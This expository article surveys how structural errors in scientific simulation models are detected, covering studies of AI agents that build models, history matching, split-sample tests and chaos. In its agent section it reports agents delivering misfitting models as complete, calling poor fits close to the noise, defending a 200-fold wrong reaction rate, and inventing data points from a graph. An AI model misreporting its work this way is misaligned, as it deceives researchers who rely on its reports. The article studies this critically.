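A model passed if r was at most √2 (about 1.41) in every recording the agent had received. If the model's own error is b and the noise is σ, the expected squared miss is σ² + b², so this limit allows a model error up to the size of the noise.

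One device was a drive train in which a battery powers an electric motor that turns a load. The smallest model that got this far, Qwen3.8 with 27.8 billion parameters, produced a version whose r was at most 1.03 in every recording. That version also passed five further tests that no agent had seen. But in the first recording, its motor drew 31.4 kJ of electrical energy and delivered 59.2 kJ of mechanical energy.

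In a real motor of this type, rotation at speed ω induces a voltage k·ω, and a current i produces a torque k·i. Both formulas use the same constant k, so the electrical power converted, k·ω·i, equals the mechanical power. Modelica's library has a motor component that uses one constant for both, but the agent assembled the motor from separate blocks and fitted two constants, 0.614 for the voltage and 1.158 for the torque. In the agent's model, each joule of electrical energy converted therefore produces 1.158/0.614 = 1.89 joules of mechanical energy.

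The measurements cannot reveal the fault. The current follows the equation

L · di/dt = U − R·i − k_e·ω

where U is the battery voltage, R the resistance, L the inductance and k_e the voltage constant. Halving all four leaves the current exactly as it was. The torque depends only on the current and the other constant, so the speed is unchanged too. The recordings covered only current and speed, and the agent's values for battery voltage, resistance and inductance were all about 1.87 times too low. A longer recording of the same two quantities would not help.

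This model is a borderline case of structural error, because setting the two constants equal and rescaling the other values would repair it. Nothing in its equations keeps the constants equal, so they don't enforce energy conservation in the motor. A simple comparison of power in and power out exposes the fault. Frochte and Schmidt applied this check to 68 models, and only this one failed. The agent's report mentioned the two constants and presented them as required by the data.

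The model did break a separate rule, because the agent had written the battery's equation itself. But if the agent had used a library part instead, the equations would have been the same, and the model would have passed the official tests while still creating energy.

Agents also made a clearer structural error with the drive train. The true device loses energy through viscous friction, which grows with speed, but several successful agents used a constant friction torque of about 17 N·m. The two are hard to distinguish because the speed stayed within 15% of its average after the start, and the brake torque, at 50 to 600 N·m, was larger than the friction. Fitted to the same data, both versions had an r of at most 1.03. A finer statistical comparison favoured viscous friction, whose total squared error, in units of the noise, was lower by about 300 over some 14,000 measurements. That is strong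 evidence for the right structure, but it changes the typical miss by only about 1%, so an agent that checks only whether r is below the limit of 1.41 will overlook it.

The switching magnet had no known right answer, so its builder judged the models. Two of them, from Opus 5 and Kimi K3, reproduced all nine features that the researchers checked, such as the closing times, and the builder could tell them apart only by reading their files. The Opus 5 file described the magnet's parts with dimensions close to the real ones. The Kimi K3 file left out one of the magnet's two poles and counted the leftover air gap twice. The builder would adapt the Opus 5 model to a new magnet shape but would refit the Kimi K3 model to new measurements.

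### Misfits that agents saw and delivered

Most of the failures in the same study were much easier to detect. Seven of the sixteen language models never produced a model that fitted within the limit. The other nine made 138 attempts on the four simulated devices, and 80 succeeded. In 39 of the 58 failures, the agent delivered a model that did not fit even the recordings used to calibrate it, typically missing them by 3.6 times the noise. All of these failures came from language models that succeeded on another device.

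The agents had evidence of the misfit. In 38 of the 39 cases, the agent's report listed the error for every recording, and in 37 its own numbers were above the limit. In 23 reports, the agent pointed out a misfit or a limitation of the structure but still delivered the model as complete. In ten, it described the fit as close to the noise when it was not.

On two devices, 17 of the 22 agents with poor fits made the same mistake with the input. The recording gave the applied force every 0.05 seconds, and these agents joined the points with straight lines, which turned each sudden step in the force into a short ramp. No parameter values can correct for that, and even the true values left errors two to six times the noise on the first recording. The fitting programs compensated by shifting the mass, and eight attempts with language models from four companies arrived at nearly the same wrong mass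 for one device. None of the 38 successful attempts on these two devices joined the points this way.

This was an operational error, since the models' equations were right. But to the agent it looked just like a structural one, a systematic misfit that no parameter could remove. Examining the misfit for a pattern was not enough, since 19 of the 22 agents with poor fits had done so, compared with 16 of the 38 that succeeded.

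The original instructions gave the noise level but no error limit. Frochte and Schmidt repeated three of the worst combinations with changed instructions. In some runs they added the limit, and in others they added both the limit and an order to compare the errors with it and repair the model. The table gives the number of successful attempts.

| Language model and device | Original instructions | Limit stated | Limit stated, with order to compare and repair |
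|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, mass on a spring | 0 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, sled with friction | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8, sled with friction | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With a stated limit, 23 of 24 agents compared their errors with it, and none described a poor fit as close to the noise. Thirteen succeeded, all by handling the input differently. The limit led the agents to report a misfit honestly and often to look for its cause, but it did not identify the cause. The researchers chose cases in which the agents had failed before, so the gain elsewhere would be smaller. A limit would not have exposed the energy-creating motor, whose error was far below it.

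### An agent that defended a wrong reaction model

A person who points out a problem does not always get a correction. Chiang and He (2026), in *False Summit and Silent Drift*, describe a researcher with no training in fluid flow who used AI agents to simulate a furnace that grows graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, on copper foil. Methane flows over the hot foil, leaves carbon on it, and hydrogen removes some of the carbon again. If θ is the share of the foil that graphene already covers, the model computes

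dθ/dt = (deposition − removal) / Γ, with deposition proportional to (1 − θ)

where Γ is the amount of carbon that fills one layer. The factor (1 − θ) stops the growth when the foil is full.

Claude Opus 4.6 made a structural error in its first version by leaving out this factor, although it had repeatedly discussed the self-limiting growth. A later version included the factor but had an upside-down formula for the density of the gas, which made the coverage reach 98.5% in half a second. In the corrected model, the reaction uses about 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ moles of methane per square metre per second, and a full layer needs 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ moles of carbon, so covering the foil should take about 90 seconds. The faulty model was about 200 times too fast, but it still converged, kept the coverage between 0 and 1, and conserved mass almost perfectly.

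The researcher asked about the speed three times, and each time the agent justified it with the Damköhler number, which compares how fast a reaction proceeds with how fast the gas delivers the reactants. The agent made its argument more detailed but did not check the equations. A manual check of each term revealed the missing factor, the problem with the density formula, a wrong unit and a hard-coded concentration. Most were operational errors, but the agent's explanation hid all of them equally well.

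Another fault was in the equation for the moving gas. The gas gets about 970 °C hotter in the furnace, and its density falls to about a quarter, but agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic started with a formula that assumes constant density. The formula made methane disappear in the hot zone, where the foil should consume it, so the error can't be seen in a normal run. It can be found by running the model again with the reactions switched off, when no methane should disappear. After the correction, the loss in that test fell below 0.01%.

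The study has only one user and one furnace, and the user classified the errors. Giving the agents a few facts from the literature, in four instructions that included the correct form of the gas equation, reduced the number of prompts needed for the final stage from 23 to 2 with GPT and from 11 to 4 with Claude. But the agent defended the 200-fold error even with these instructions, which included tracking coverage but did not spell out the (1 − θ) factor.

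### How often agents ignore evidence

A much larger study suggests that this lapse was not isolated. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight fields, including molecular simulation and the identification of unknown chemicals. In a sample of the agents' written records, they labelled steps such as stating a hypothesis, collecting evidence or changing a conclusion. In 68% of these records, an agent collected evidence and went on without using it. Agents revised a belief because evidence contradicted it in only 26% of the records.

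A language model did the labelling, and it agreed with human experts on 95.7% of the labels in a check of 25 records. The 68% is harder to interpret. It includes records where the unused result was unimportant, and the share was highest, at 82%, in routine work such as running simulations, where the best agents also scored highest. So ignoring evidence seems to do little harm when the standard procedure is right. It would do more harm when there is a structural error, because following the procedure correctly then still gives a wrong answer.

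The researchers conclude that the habit comes from the underlying language model and that better surrounding software cannot fix it. In their analysis, differences in the language models' reasoning ability explained 41.4% of the variation in success, and the surrounding software explained 1.5%. But they compared only two general ways of connecting a language model to its tools, and neither supplied expert knowledge or a standard for an acceptable answer. Frochte and Schmidt changed an agent's behaviour by adding one sentence about a limit, so task-specific instructions matter more than the 1.5% suggests. The language models in the larger study (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) are also well behind the current ones.

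### Faults that agents did find

The strongest agents, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did much better. They solved all four simulated devices in every attempt, with at least three attempts per device, though three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate of 29%. These tasks required them to find missing processes. The description of the mass on a spring omitted damping, and the description of the sled omitted friction. For the drive train, the agents learned only that the speed fell slowly during long runs and recovered after servicing, and had to work out that the battery was draining. The effects of the missing processes showed clearly in the recordings, and the agents were free to add a component. An agent calibrating VIC with six numbers cannot add one, however capable it is.

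The instructions can also ask for alternatives. In a second task, Bhave and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to model how deuterium, a form of hydrogen, escapes from tungsten coated with a thin layer of oxide. No published model existed. The researchers asked the agent which physical mechanisms might explain the measurements, and it proposed two structures. The first treated the oxide as a separate region, but this was needlessly complicated and the team soon replaced it with a continuous version. When the agent had to read data points from a published graph, it invented some of them without expressing any doubt, so the team had to read the graph by hand.

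In the carbon-credit check described earlier, a gap of 55 percentage points between three models led the agent to look for the cause and reject the claim. This is good evidence that an agent can act on an obvious warning, but weaker evidence about how agents handle structural error, because the two faults it found were wrong configurations and Li and colleagues chose the example as a demonstration.

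None of these studies measured how often human modellers would have noticed the same faults. Experts miss some of them, as the snow modellers and Kelvin did.

Agents change how much time people spend with a model. Bhave and colleagues estimate that a task like their tritium simulation used to take an experienced developer four to five days. With an agent, someone who hardly knew the physics finished it in about six hours, though this was not a controlled comparison. They also report that reviewing the output took more work as the agent produced more of it.

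## Tests that tell a wrong structure from a wrong parameter

When a model disagrees with observations, a modeller has to decide whether to look for better parameter values or better equations. Most tests that help with this decision check whether any one set of parameter values fits all the evidence at once. If one does, changing the values is enough to remove the misfit. Otherwise, the fault lies in the model's structure or in the data, and further calibration can only hide it.

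The principle is hard to apply because every measurement has some error, so someone must decide how large a mismatch between model and data is acceptable, and because a model with 30 parameters has far more possible settings than anyone can run. History matching, a statistical method, deals with both difficulties.

### History matching step by step

The modeller starts with a range of plausible values for each parameter, usually from experts, and runs the model at a few hundred settings spread across these ranges. Modellers call these runs a perturbed-parameter ensemble. A climate model is too slow for many more runs, so the modeller uses the ensemble to train an emulator, a fast statistical model that predicts the output for any setting and gives a margin of error.

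The emulator makes it possible to score a very large number of settings. The score, called implausibility, is the misfit divided by the combined uncertainty:

I(x) = |E[f(x)] − z| / √(V_emulator + V_discrepancy + V_measurement)

Here x is a setting, E[f(x)] is the emulator's prediction and z is the observation. The three variances represent the emulator's error, the modeller's allowance for structural error and the measurement error. If there are several observations, the setting gets the largest of its scores, so a single poor match can rule it out. *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) uses the common cut-off of 3, because at least 95% of any single-peaked distribution lies within three standard deviations of its mean.

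The modeller discards every setting that scores above the cut-off, runs the model again at settings in the remaining region, trains a new emulator and repeats. For a three-parameter predator-prey model, one round reduced Goldstein and colleagues' 750 runs to 60. According to *Bayesian uncertainty analysis for complex systems biology models* (2016), some outputs that are too erratic to emulate at first become easy to emulate once the region shrinks.

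A surviving setting isn't necessarily a good one, because the score is low either when the prediction is close to the observation or when one of the uncertainties is large (*Semi-automatic tuning of coupled climate models with multiple intrinsic timescales*, 2022). *Emulation and History Matching using the hmer Package* (2022) therefore calls such settings "not-yet-ruled-out".

### Two observations that no value satisfies

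In the earlier example of the river below the dam, the soil drains at k = 0.1 and the gauge shows 5 mm a day. Suppose the modeller, who doesn't know about the dam, has two measurements. The flow on day two is 5 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, and the soil holds 82 mm at the end of day four, with a standard deviation of 5 mm. The one-store model runs fast enough to need no emulator, and the modeller does not yet allow for structural error.

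| k | Flow on day two (mm) | Score for flow | Soil water on day four (mm) | Score for soil water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 5.04 | 0.1 | 105.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.05 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 101.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.06 | 7.44 | 4.9 | 97.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.08 | 9.76 | 9.5 | 89.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.10 | 12.00 | 14.0 | 82.1 | 0.0 |

The flow data rule out every k above 0.052 and the soil water data rule out every k below 0.061, so no value of k fits both. With the flow data alone, k = 0.04 would have looked like an excellent fit.

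The test depends on the precision of the second measurement. If the soil water measurement had a standard deviation of 10 mm, the test would keep every k from 0.028 to 0.052 and fail to reveal the dam. History matching misses any structural error that the parameters can compensate for within the measurement error, and any error in a quantity that nobody measured.

Ordinary calibration would have returned a best value of k in either case. *Model dispersion with PRISM* (2019) describes this as a main difference between calibration and history matching, which can show that no best setting exists.

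### Too few samples

The acceptable region can also appear empty because the search sampled too few settings. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (Yang, Semie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of five parameters, each of which the observations restrict to 5% of its range. The acceptable region is then 0.05⁵, or about 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, of the original space. A million random settings contain 0.31 acceptable ones on average, and there is a 73% chance that they contain none, even though good settings exist and the structure may be fine.

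The remedy is to search again with about 100 times as many settings, which an emulator makes feasible. A hundred million settings should contain about 31 acceptable ones, so a second empty result is good evidence of a real conflict, though not proof. If the observations restricted eight parameters this tightly, even a hundred million settings would contain only 0.004 acceptable ones on average.

### Widening the tolerance or dropping an observation

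A modeller who finds a conflict can allow for structural error and accept worse fits, or drop one of the conflicting observations. The choice affects the parameter estimates, as in the one-store model, where the true value of k is 0.1.

| Treatment of the conflict | Values of k that survive |
|---|---|
| No allowance for structural error | None |
| Allowance on both observations (1 mm for flow, 5 mm for soil water) | 0.046 to 0.068 |
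| Allowance on the flow only (3 mm) | 0.061 to 0.120 |
| Flow dropped | 0.061 to 0.145 |
| Soil water dropped | 0.028 to 0.052 |

A general allowance produces a compromise that fits neither observation well and excludes the true value. An allowance on the flow alone works, but only someone who suspected the dam would put it there. Dropping the flow also works, unlike dropping the soil water, but with only these two observations the scores can't show which one to drop.

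### Yang and colleagues: excluding the conflicting variables

Yang and colleagues automated the second approach in a procedure published in September 2026. They tested it on a version of CAM6, the atmosphere part of NCAR's climate model, that uses a neural network in place of the formulas for autoconversion and accretion. They ran the model 100 times with different values of 34 parameters, and no run matched the observed global averages of both the heat that clouds trap and the heat that the planet radiates to space.

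The procedure compares the model with observations in separate bands of latitude, because errors of opposite sign can cancel in a global average. Each emulator uses only the two parameters that most affect the quantity it predicts, because a hundred runs give a grid of ten values for each of two parameters but only about five for each of three. A parameter setting passes if the observation lies within two standard deviations of the emulator's prediction, with no allowance for structural error.

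The procedure then counts how many of a million settings satisfy each pair of observations that depend on the same two parameters. If almost none do, the pair conflicts, and the procedure removes the observation that appears in the most conflicts. In one group, the heat trapped by clouds between 65° and 70° south appeared in three of the four conflicting pairs, so it was removed first. Yang and colleagues argue that this loses little information, because neighbouring latitude bands carry much of it and are often less affected by the structural error.

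After the first round, the surviving parameter region was about 0.29% of its original size. In the second round, the best new run had a smaller typical error than default CAM6 for all six fitted quantities. The researchers also checked the method by treating one run of the model as the observations. In ten such trials, the true parameter values always survived. This is a useful test of the search, but it includes no structural error because the same model produced the "observations".

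Yang and colleagues then widened the tolerance from 2 to 2.5 standard deviations and made it harder for the procedure to exclude an observation. Many observations became useless because almost every setting now satisfied them. The rainfall between 45° and 50° south, which had been excluded before, was now included. It alone restricted the size at which ice crystals turn into snow to a narrow, wrong range, and the heat trapped by clouds near 50° north ended up further from the observations than under the stricter rule. They conclude that the tolerance biased the parameter towards compensating for structural error, but limit the finding to their own method, which gives every observation equal weight. In the one-store model, an allowance placed on the right observation did no harm, which supports that caution.

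Dropping observations can also make a model worse at matching them. In another version, the researchers ignored the heat trapped by clouds. The global error in outgoing heat fell from 4.12 watts per square metre with the default settings to 0.19 or less in the two best runs, but the error in the trapped heat rose from 0.77 to about 5. The procedure records what it left out, which anyone using those runs to study clouds needs to know.

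Yang and colleagues assumed that the observations were exact, so a biased satellite record would look like structural error. They also left out two cloud variables, knowing that CAM6 simulates them badly. An agent with a finished ensemble could run the whole procedure unaided, including the denser search. Whether trapped heat or outgoing heat matters more depends on the model's purpose, and Yang and colleagues leave that decision to experts.

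### Prévost and colleagues: diagnosing without choosing

In *Detection of potential structural deficiencies in a global aerosol model*, Prévost, Regayre and colleagues (2026) look for the same kind of conflict but stop before selecting any parameter values. They used 221 runs of the UK Earth System Model that varied 37 parameters, and emulated a million variants. They then compared these variants with measurements of airborne particles and sulfur dioxide across Europe in January 2017.

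One conflict concerned sulfate, fine particles that form mainly from the sulfur in fuel. For each region, the researchers kept the 5,000 variants closest to the measurements. The sets for western and northern Europe had no variants in common, even with 50,000 variants in each. With 235,000 in each, they shared 422, whereas two unrelated sets of that size would share about 55,000. Even those 422 simulated too little sulfate in the west and too much in the north, and they simulated most of the other quantities worse than before.

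To find the cause, the researchers compared the parameter values in the two sets. Those in the western set tended towards less acidic cloud droplets, in which more sulfate forms, and those in the northern set towards more acidic ones. The model uses one acidity for the whole globe. Prévost and colleagues expect the obvious fix, letting acidity vary with pollution, to make the conflict worse, because polluted air makes droplets more acidic and the model already produces too little sulfate in the polluted west. They suspect the cause is the model's simplified treatment of the chemicals that turn sulfur dioxide into sulfate. An agent could find the conflict unaided, but working out which equation to suspect took knowledge of atmospheric chemistry.

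A conflict may also have a cause outside the equations, such as an error in the forcing. The model simulated far too many particles in the air over southern Italy, probably because its volcanic emissions were averages from the 1970s to 1997, while Mount Etna was quieter than usual in January 2017.

The model could not easily match both sulfate and the total haze. In the public review of *Detection of structural deficiencies in a global aerosol model*, the paper's earlier version, referee Hunter Brown asked whether the model could have done so if the ensemble had also varied dust emissions. A conflict shows only that varying the chosen parameters cannot resolve it. Prévost and colleagues accept this and write of "potential" structural deficiencies. Their leading suspected cause of the haze mismatch is the absence of nitrate, a kind of particle that varying the existing parameters could not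 add.

Leaving the conflict unresolved helps a developer who can rewrite the chemistry, but a user who has to run the model this month needs parameter values. For that user, excluding observations is better than forcing a compromise between them, as long as the exclusions are listed with the result. The list may be long. Prévost and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same model in which only 13 of 450 measurements could be used before conflicts began to weaken the result.

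### How large the allowance should be

The alternative to both is the discrepancy approach, which keeps every observation and adds a term for structural error to the uncertainty. Prévost and colleagues object that the size of this term is a matter of judgement. If it is too small, the method discards good settings, and if it is too large, the method keeps bad ones.

mogp-emulator's *Expert Assessment of Model Discrepancy* recommends basing this judgement on the model's known defects. The scientist lists them, estimates how far repairing each one would shift each output, and turns these estimates into standard deviations. If two unrelated defects would shift the flow by about 3 mm and 4 mm, the combined allowance is √(3² + 4²) = 5 mm. The allowance then applies to the outputs that the defects affect, as in the third row of the table above. Estimating it from data instead takes many observations.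 mogp-emulator's *Formal Assessment of Model Discrepancy* describes a model of galaxy formation with 11 observations, too few to determine with any precision the three numbers that describe its discrepancy.

A sensible order is to search first with no allowance, to expose conflicts, and then to add allowances for known defects. The first step needs little judgement from an agent. For the second, an agent could list defects from the model's documentation and published evaluations, but a defect that nobody has described would get no allowance.

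### Testing on conditions that the calibration did not use

Modellers use history matching to look for conflicts within the available evidence. They can also withhold some of the evidence and test the model against it. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, arranged such tests for river models in a hierarchy, so that models meant for harder tasks face harder tests.

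| Test | Calibrate on | Test on | Suits a model meant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | One period | Another period at the same gauge | Filling gaps in a record |
| Proxy-basin | One catchment | A similar catchment nearby | A river without a gauge |
| Differential split-sample | Dry years, for example | Wet years at the same gauge | A changed climate |
| Proxy-basin differential split-sample | Dry years in one catchment | Wet years in another | A changed climate on a river without a gauge |

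The calibrated one-store model, with k = 0.044, passes the simplest test as long as the storms are alike, but it would fail a proxy-basin test. In a neighbouring valley with the same soil and no dam, 41.94 mm would flow out over the four days, but the model would predict 20.01 mm.

Such a failure shows that something in the model doesn't transfer, but not whether it is the structure or a parameter. The neighbouring soil might really drain faster, which would be a difference in a parameter. Recalibrating in the second valley gives k = 0.1, but the modeller still has to explain why two similar soils need such different values. The tests also miss a fault whose effect is the same in both samples. Splitting the upper Mekong record would probably not have distinguished the model versions with and without reservoirs, since they fitted daily flow equally well. Klemeš described passing the tests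 as a necessary but not sufficient condition for an adequate model.

An agent can run all four tests unaided if it has the records, and splitting a record by rainfall takes a few lines of code. It must not readjust the model after seeing the test result, because that makes the test period part of the calibration. If the record has no contrasting years, no way of splitting it will show how the model behaves in a new climate.

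### The ice age that CESM2 made too cold

Climate scientists can't test a model against the warmer climate they want to predict, because it hasn't happened yet. They can test it against a very different past climate, like the peak of the last ice age about 21,000 years ago. Estimates from traces such as those in ocean sediments suggest that the world was then roughly 5.6 °C colder than in pre-industrial times (range 4.4 to 6.8 °C).

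CESM2, the NCAR climate model that contains CAM6, reproduces the warming of the twentieth century well. Its climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles, is 5.6 °C, compared with 2 to 4 °C in earlier versions. A model whose sensitivity is too high can still match the past century if its aerosols cool it too much. However, CESM2's simulation of the ice age was at least 5 °C too cold.

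To find out why, Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2022) changed one part of the cloud scheme at a time in a coarser version of the model (*LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2*). They kept the tunable parameters fixed in the ice-age runs, so each difference comes from the part they changed.

| Version of the cloud scheme | Ice-age cooling after 100 simulated years (°C) | Climate sensitivity (°C) |
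|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| All parts from the previous model | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Old turbulence and shallow clouds | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Old formation of ice crystals | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Old treatment of droplets, crystals and rain | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Standard, without the cap on ice crystals | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Standard, without the cap and with shorter time steps | 6.4 | 4.0 |

The cap, left over from an older version of the code, limited the number of ice crystals in a cloud. When developers added a new way for crystals to form, nobody updated the cap. New ice then made existing crystals heavier instead of adding more of them, and they fell out of the clouds too quickly. Removing the cap alone produced about ten times the observed number of crystals at middle latitudes. Cutting the time step for the cloud calculations from 600 to 75 seconds corrected that. Part of the problem was therefore numerical,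 and a time-step refinement test could have found it without simulating an ice age.

With both changes and some minor tuning, the model had a sensitivity of 3.9 °C and still matched the twentieth century. Its simulated ice age cooled by 6.7 °C after 500 simulated years, at the cold end of the estimate. The repaired model simulates the extent of clouds better than the standard one, but simulates their effect on radiation slightly worse. A developer who judged it by today's radiation alone might therefore have rejected the repair.

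The ice age showed that the model was wrong, and the swaps showed where a repair would work. The researchers did not test whether retuning the standard scheme could have done the same. Several of the versions with old parts also gave a realistic ice age, and they chose among the candidates on physical grounds. Nor did the repair remove every fault. *Perturbing parameters to understand cloud contributions to climate change* (2023) compares perturbed-parameter ensembles of the two models and finds that the extra heat from changing clouds fell from 0.56 to 0.36 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. The part that comes from high clouds rising in a warmer climate stayed as large as before, relative to what other evidence suggests. (The two ensembles also assumed different background conditions, so the comparison isn't clean.)

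An agent could run most of the swaps if the software offers the old schemes as options. Finding the cap meant reading the code and understanding why someone had put it there. An ice-age run also needs other scientists' reconstructions of ice sheets, greenhouse gases and temperatures, and few models have a comparable record of the past to test against.

### Extreme inputs and physical laws

Some checks need no observations at all. A modeller can feed the model extreme inputs and see whether the output breaks a physical rule. Suppose no rain falls on the one-store catchment for a month. With k = 0.1 and 2 mm of evaporation a day, the exact solution is

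S = 120 · e^(−0.1t) − 20

where t is the time in days. After 18 days the store is empty, and then it holds less than nothing and the river runs backwards.

Shorter time steps don't help, because the exact solution also goes negative. Changing k doesn't help either, because storage always tends toward −2/k. The cause is structural. The equation removes 2 mm a day even from dry soil, while real evaporation falls as soil dries.

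Comparing a motor's power in and power out is the same kind of check, and it exposed the model that created energy. An agent can run these checks unaided with a short list of general rules, such as no negative amounts and no energy from nothing. The checks miss any fault that breaks no rule, such as the missing dam.

### Removing or swapping one process

Running a model with and without one process shows how much the output depends on it, as the two versions of VIC did for reservoirs on the upper Mekong. If the difference is too small to matter for the question asked, the modeller can stop worrying about that process. Otherwise, they need evidence about which version is right. The fit alone can mislead because errors can cancel, as they did in the pair of rain formulas.

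An agent can do this easily where the software has a switch for the process, as VIC does for lakes. Without one, the agent has to write the process itself, which brings back the risk of silent coding errors. Either way, someone has to think of the process first.

### Listing and varying the defaults

The last check is to list everything the model holds fixed and vary each item. Goldstein and colleagues call the resulting spread internal discrepancy, meaning the part of structural error that experiments on the model itself can measure. They suggest varying, for example, parameters that users normally leave alone, starting conditions, forcing, solver accuracy, and constants that might in reality change over time.

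Goldstein and colleagues tried this on the predator–prey model. Its users normally start with exactly 2,000 prey and 800 predators and keep the three rates constant. Goldstein and colleagues instead ran one setting 200 times with slightly different starting numbers and rates that drifted with the seasons. The starting numbers mattered most early on, while the drifting rates sometimes mattered most later. The total spread was well below the 15% allowance they had begun with, so they could replace that cautious guess with a smaller, measured allowance. When they repeated this for all 60 surviving settings, the spread differed between them, so a single allowance for the whole model would have been wrong.

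This check best suits an agent because it consists of many small runs and careful records. It would have caught the compressibility default that JutulGPT left out of its log. But the agent can only vary numbers it has access to, and Goldstein and colleagues advise programmers to write simulators with such experiments in mind.

The remaining discrepancy is external, and no experiment on the model can measure it. The "real" populations in the example came from a richer simulation whose rates drifted over time. The researchers included a drift because they suspected a seasonal effect. If they hadn't, they would have varied only the starting numbers, and the measured spread would have been too small.

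## How far a structurally imperfect model can be trusted

A model can pass every test in the previous section and still contain structural error. People rely on such models anyway to size culverts and plan for a warmer climate, often with good results. Philosophers of science disagree about when that trust is justified. Some hold that a model can be trusted only for particular questions, some base trust on the track record of the process that produced the result, and some argue that in certain systems even a tiny structural error makes precise forecasts worthless.

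### Adequacy for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2009 that observations can support the hypothesis that a climate model is adequate for a stated purpose, such as projecting the global temperature in 2100 to within half a degree. In her view, scientists should stop asking whether observations confirm the model itself, because it is already known to be false in places. *Climate modelling and structural stability* (Lam 2021) likewise starts from the idea that a climate model needs to represent only what matters for its builders' purposes.

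The one-store model without a dam can be accurate enough for estimating long-term supply but not for estimating the flow on a particular day. Suppose the catchment sends 400 mm of water a year down the river and the reservoir can hold at most 150 mm. Over thirty years 12,000 mm flows out, and the dam can change that total by at most 150 mm, or 1.25%, if nobody pipes water out of the reservoir and little evaporates from it. A planner who needs the long-term supply to within 5% can use the model. On day two of the earlier storm, the same run gives 12 mm when the river carries 5 mm, so someone who wants to ford the river that day can't rely on it.

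Parker's *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020) adds that adequacy also depends on who uses the model, how they use it and in what circumstances. A model whose flood peaks are always too high can serve an engineer who knows this and needs only an upper limit, but it will mislead an engineer who takes the peaks at face value. An AI agent that passes those peaks to another program bypasses the person who knew about the bias. A very accurate model that takes a week to run is inadequate for a flood warning due in an hour.

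The main objection is that adequacy is hard to establish for conditions nobody has observed, which are often the ones people ask about. A good match with past data helps only if an inadequate model would probably have failed to match them. Suppose a modeller thinks a model is equally likely to be adequate or inadequate for a wetter climate. If tuning would make either kind of model fit the past 90% of the time, a good fit leaves the probability of adequacy at 50%. If an adequate model would pass a test on unusually wet years 80% of the time and an inadequate one 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability to 80%. CESM2 fitted the twentieth century well but failed on the ice age, which was therefore a far more informative test of that model.

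Knowledge of the omitted process can sometimes replace observations. The 1.25% limit above, for example, can be calculated from the size of the reservoir without a flow record. But this works only for omissions that someone has noticed, and nobody had noticed that models left out the cloud-particle reactions over Antarctica.

### A small error in a fish pond

Parker's view allows a model with small errors to be adequate for many forecasts. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that in nonlinear systems a small structural error can ruin a forecast, even one expressed as probabilities. (In a nonlinear system, the response is not proportional to the cause.) They imagine a demon who knows the true law for the number of fish in a pond and an apprentice whose model is very slightly wrong. The density x is the number of fish as a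 share of the most the pond can hold. The apprentice's model gives next week's density as

m = 4x(1 − x)

which mathematicians call the logistic map. The demon's law has an extra term with a weight of 0.1, and it simplifies to

next week's density = m − 0.02·m·(1 − m)

The two laws differ most when m is 0.5, and then only by 0.005. Here are both, starting from exactly the same density.

| Week | Apprentice's model | True density | Gap |
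|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 | 0.102 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 | 0.304 |

The logistic map is chaotic, so small differences double every week on average until they are as large as the system allows. Forecasters usually deal with chaos by running the model from many slightly different starting points and reporting the spread as probabilities. If the apprentice does this knowing only that the density starts between 0.2999 and 0.3001, the model puts it between 0.420 and 0.475 in week eight. The true range is 0.319 to 0.372, so the apprentice would call the real outcome nearly impossible.

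Frigg and colleagues ran this test with 1,024 starting points and a true starting density chosen at random. The model's probabilities and the true ones overlapped well after two and four weeks but hardly at all after eight. They then repeated the test from 2,048 random starts. At eight weeks the model's probabilities were close to the true ones in only about a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were about as far off as in the first test. A forecaster who has only the imperfect model cannot tell which cases are the accurate ones.

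Relying on a forecast that looks nearly right can also lose money. In a second experiment, the apprentice opened a casino that took bets on the density four weeks ahead and set the odds from the model's probabilities. Nine gamblers, none of whom knew more than the casino, started with £1,000 each. Each staked a tenth of their money on outcomes within one band of probability. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their original money. Frigg and colleagues then gave the casino £1 million and ran the game from 2,048 different starting points. Most of the casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds, and none lasted more than 40.

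Frigg and colleagues call this loss of forecasting ability the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect of chaos, and consider it more serious than the butterfly effect. Probabilities can express ignorance of a system's starting point, but there is no comparable remedy for ignorance of the law that governs it. Frigg and colleagues reject the idea of weighting the forecasts of every possible model by the probability that the model is right, because nobody can say what the set of all possible models contains, or how to spread probability over it without being arbitrary. Leonard Smith, who co-wrote the paper, also argues in *On the Impact(s) of Structural Model Error on Simulation Modelling* (2018) that structural error challenges both ensemble forecasts and the statistical methods that use a discrepancy function.

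### How special the pond is

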